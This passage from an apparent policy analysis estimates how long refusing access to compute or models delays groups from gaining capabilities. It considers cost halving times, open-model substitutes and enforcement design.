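| 2 | 5 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 27 months | 53 months |

The halving times are those found for language and image models, and cheaper chips would shorten the delays further. The starting cost doesn't appear in the formula, so a refusal that doubles the price delays a $100 million capability by the same amount of time as a $1 million one. The refusal works only on customers for whom the higher price is too much, so a government willing to pay ten times the price would hardly wait. Sytsma likewise finds that such tools mainly affect those near the point where the capability becomes worth its cost.

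*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) similarly concludes that withholding model weights has little effect on those who have substitutes and much more on those who don't. The same reasoning applies to chips, so refusing Pelican Ridge might stop a small criminal group for years but a state intelligence service for only a few weeks. The delay also ends early if someone publishes a comparable model. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, so a refusal would need to be very well timed to keep hacking skills from a group for much longer than that.

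The delay can still be useful if someone acts during it. Sytsma recommends enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of groups rises, which would favour automatic checks of billing records over individual interviews. He also recommends using the delay to address whatever else a group needs to turn a capability into harm. For a biological weapon, that includes DNA, laboratory equipment and people who can grow cells, and these may remain scarce long after the model costs less than the university's $140,000 rental.
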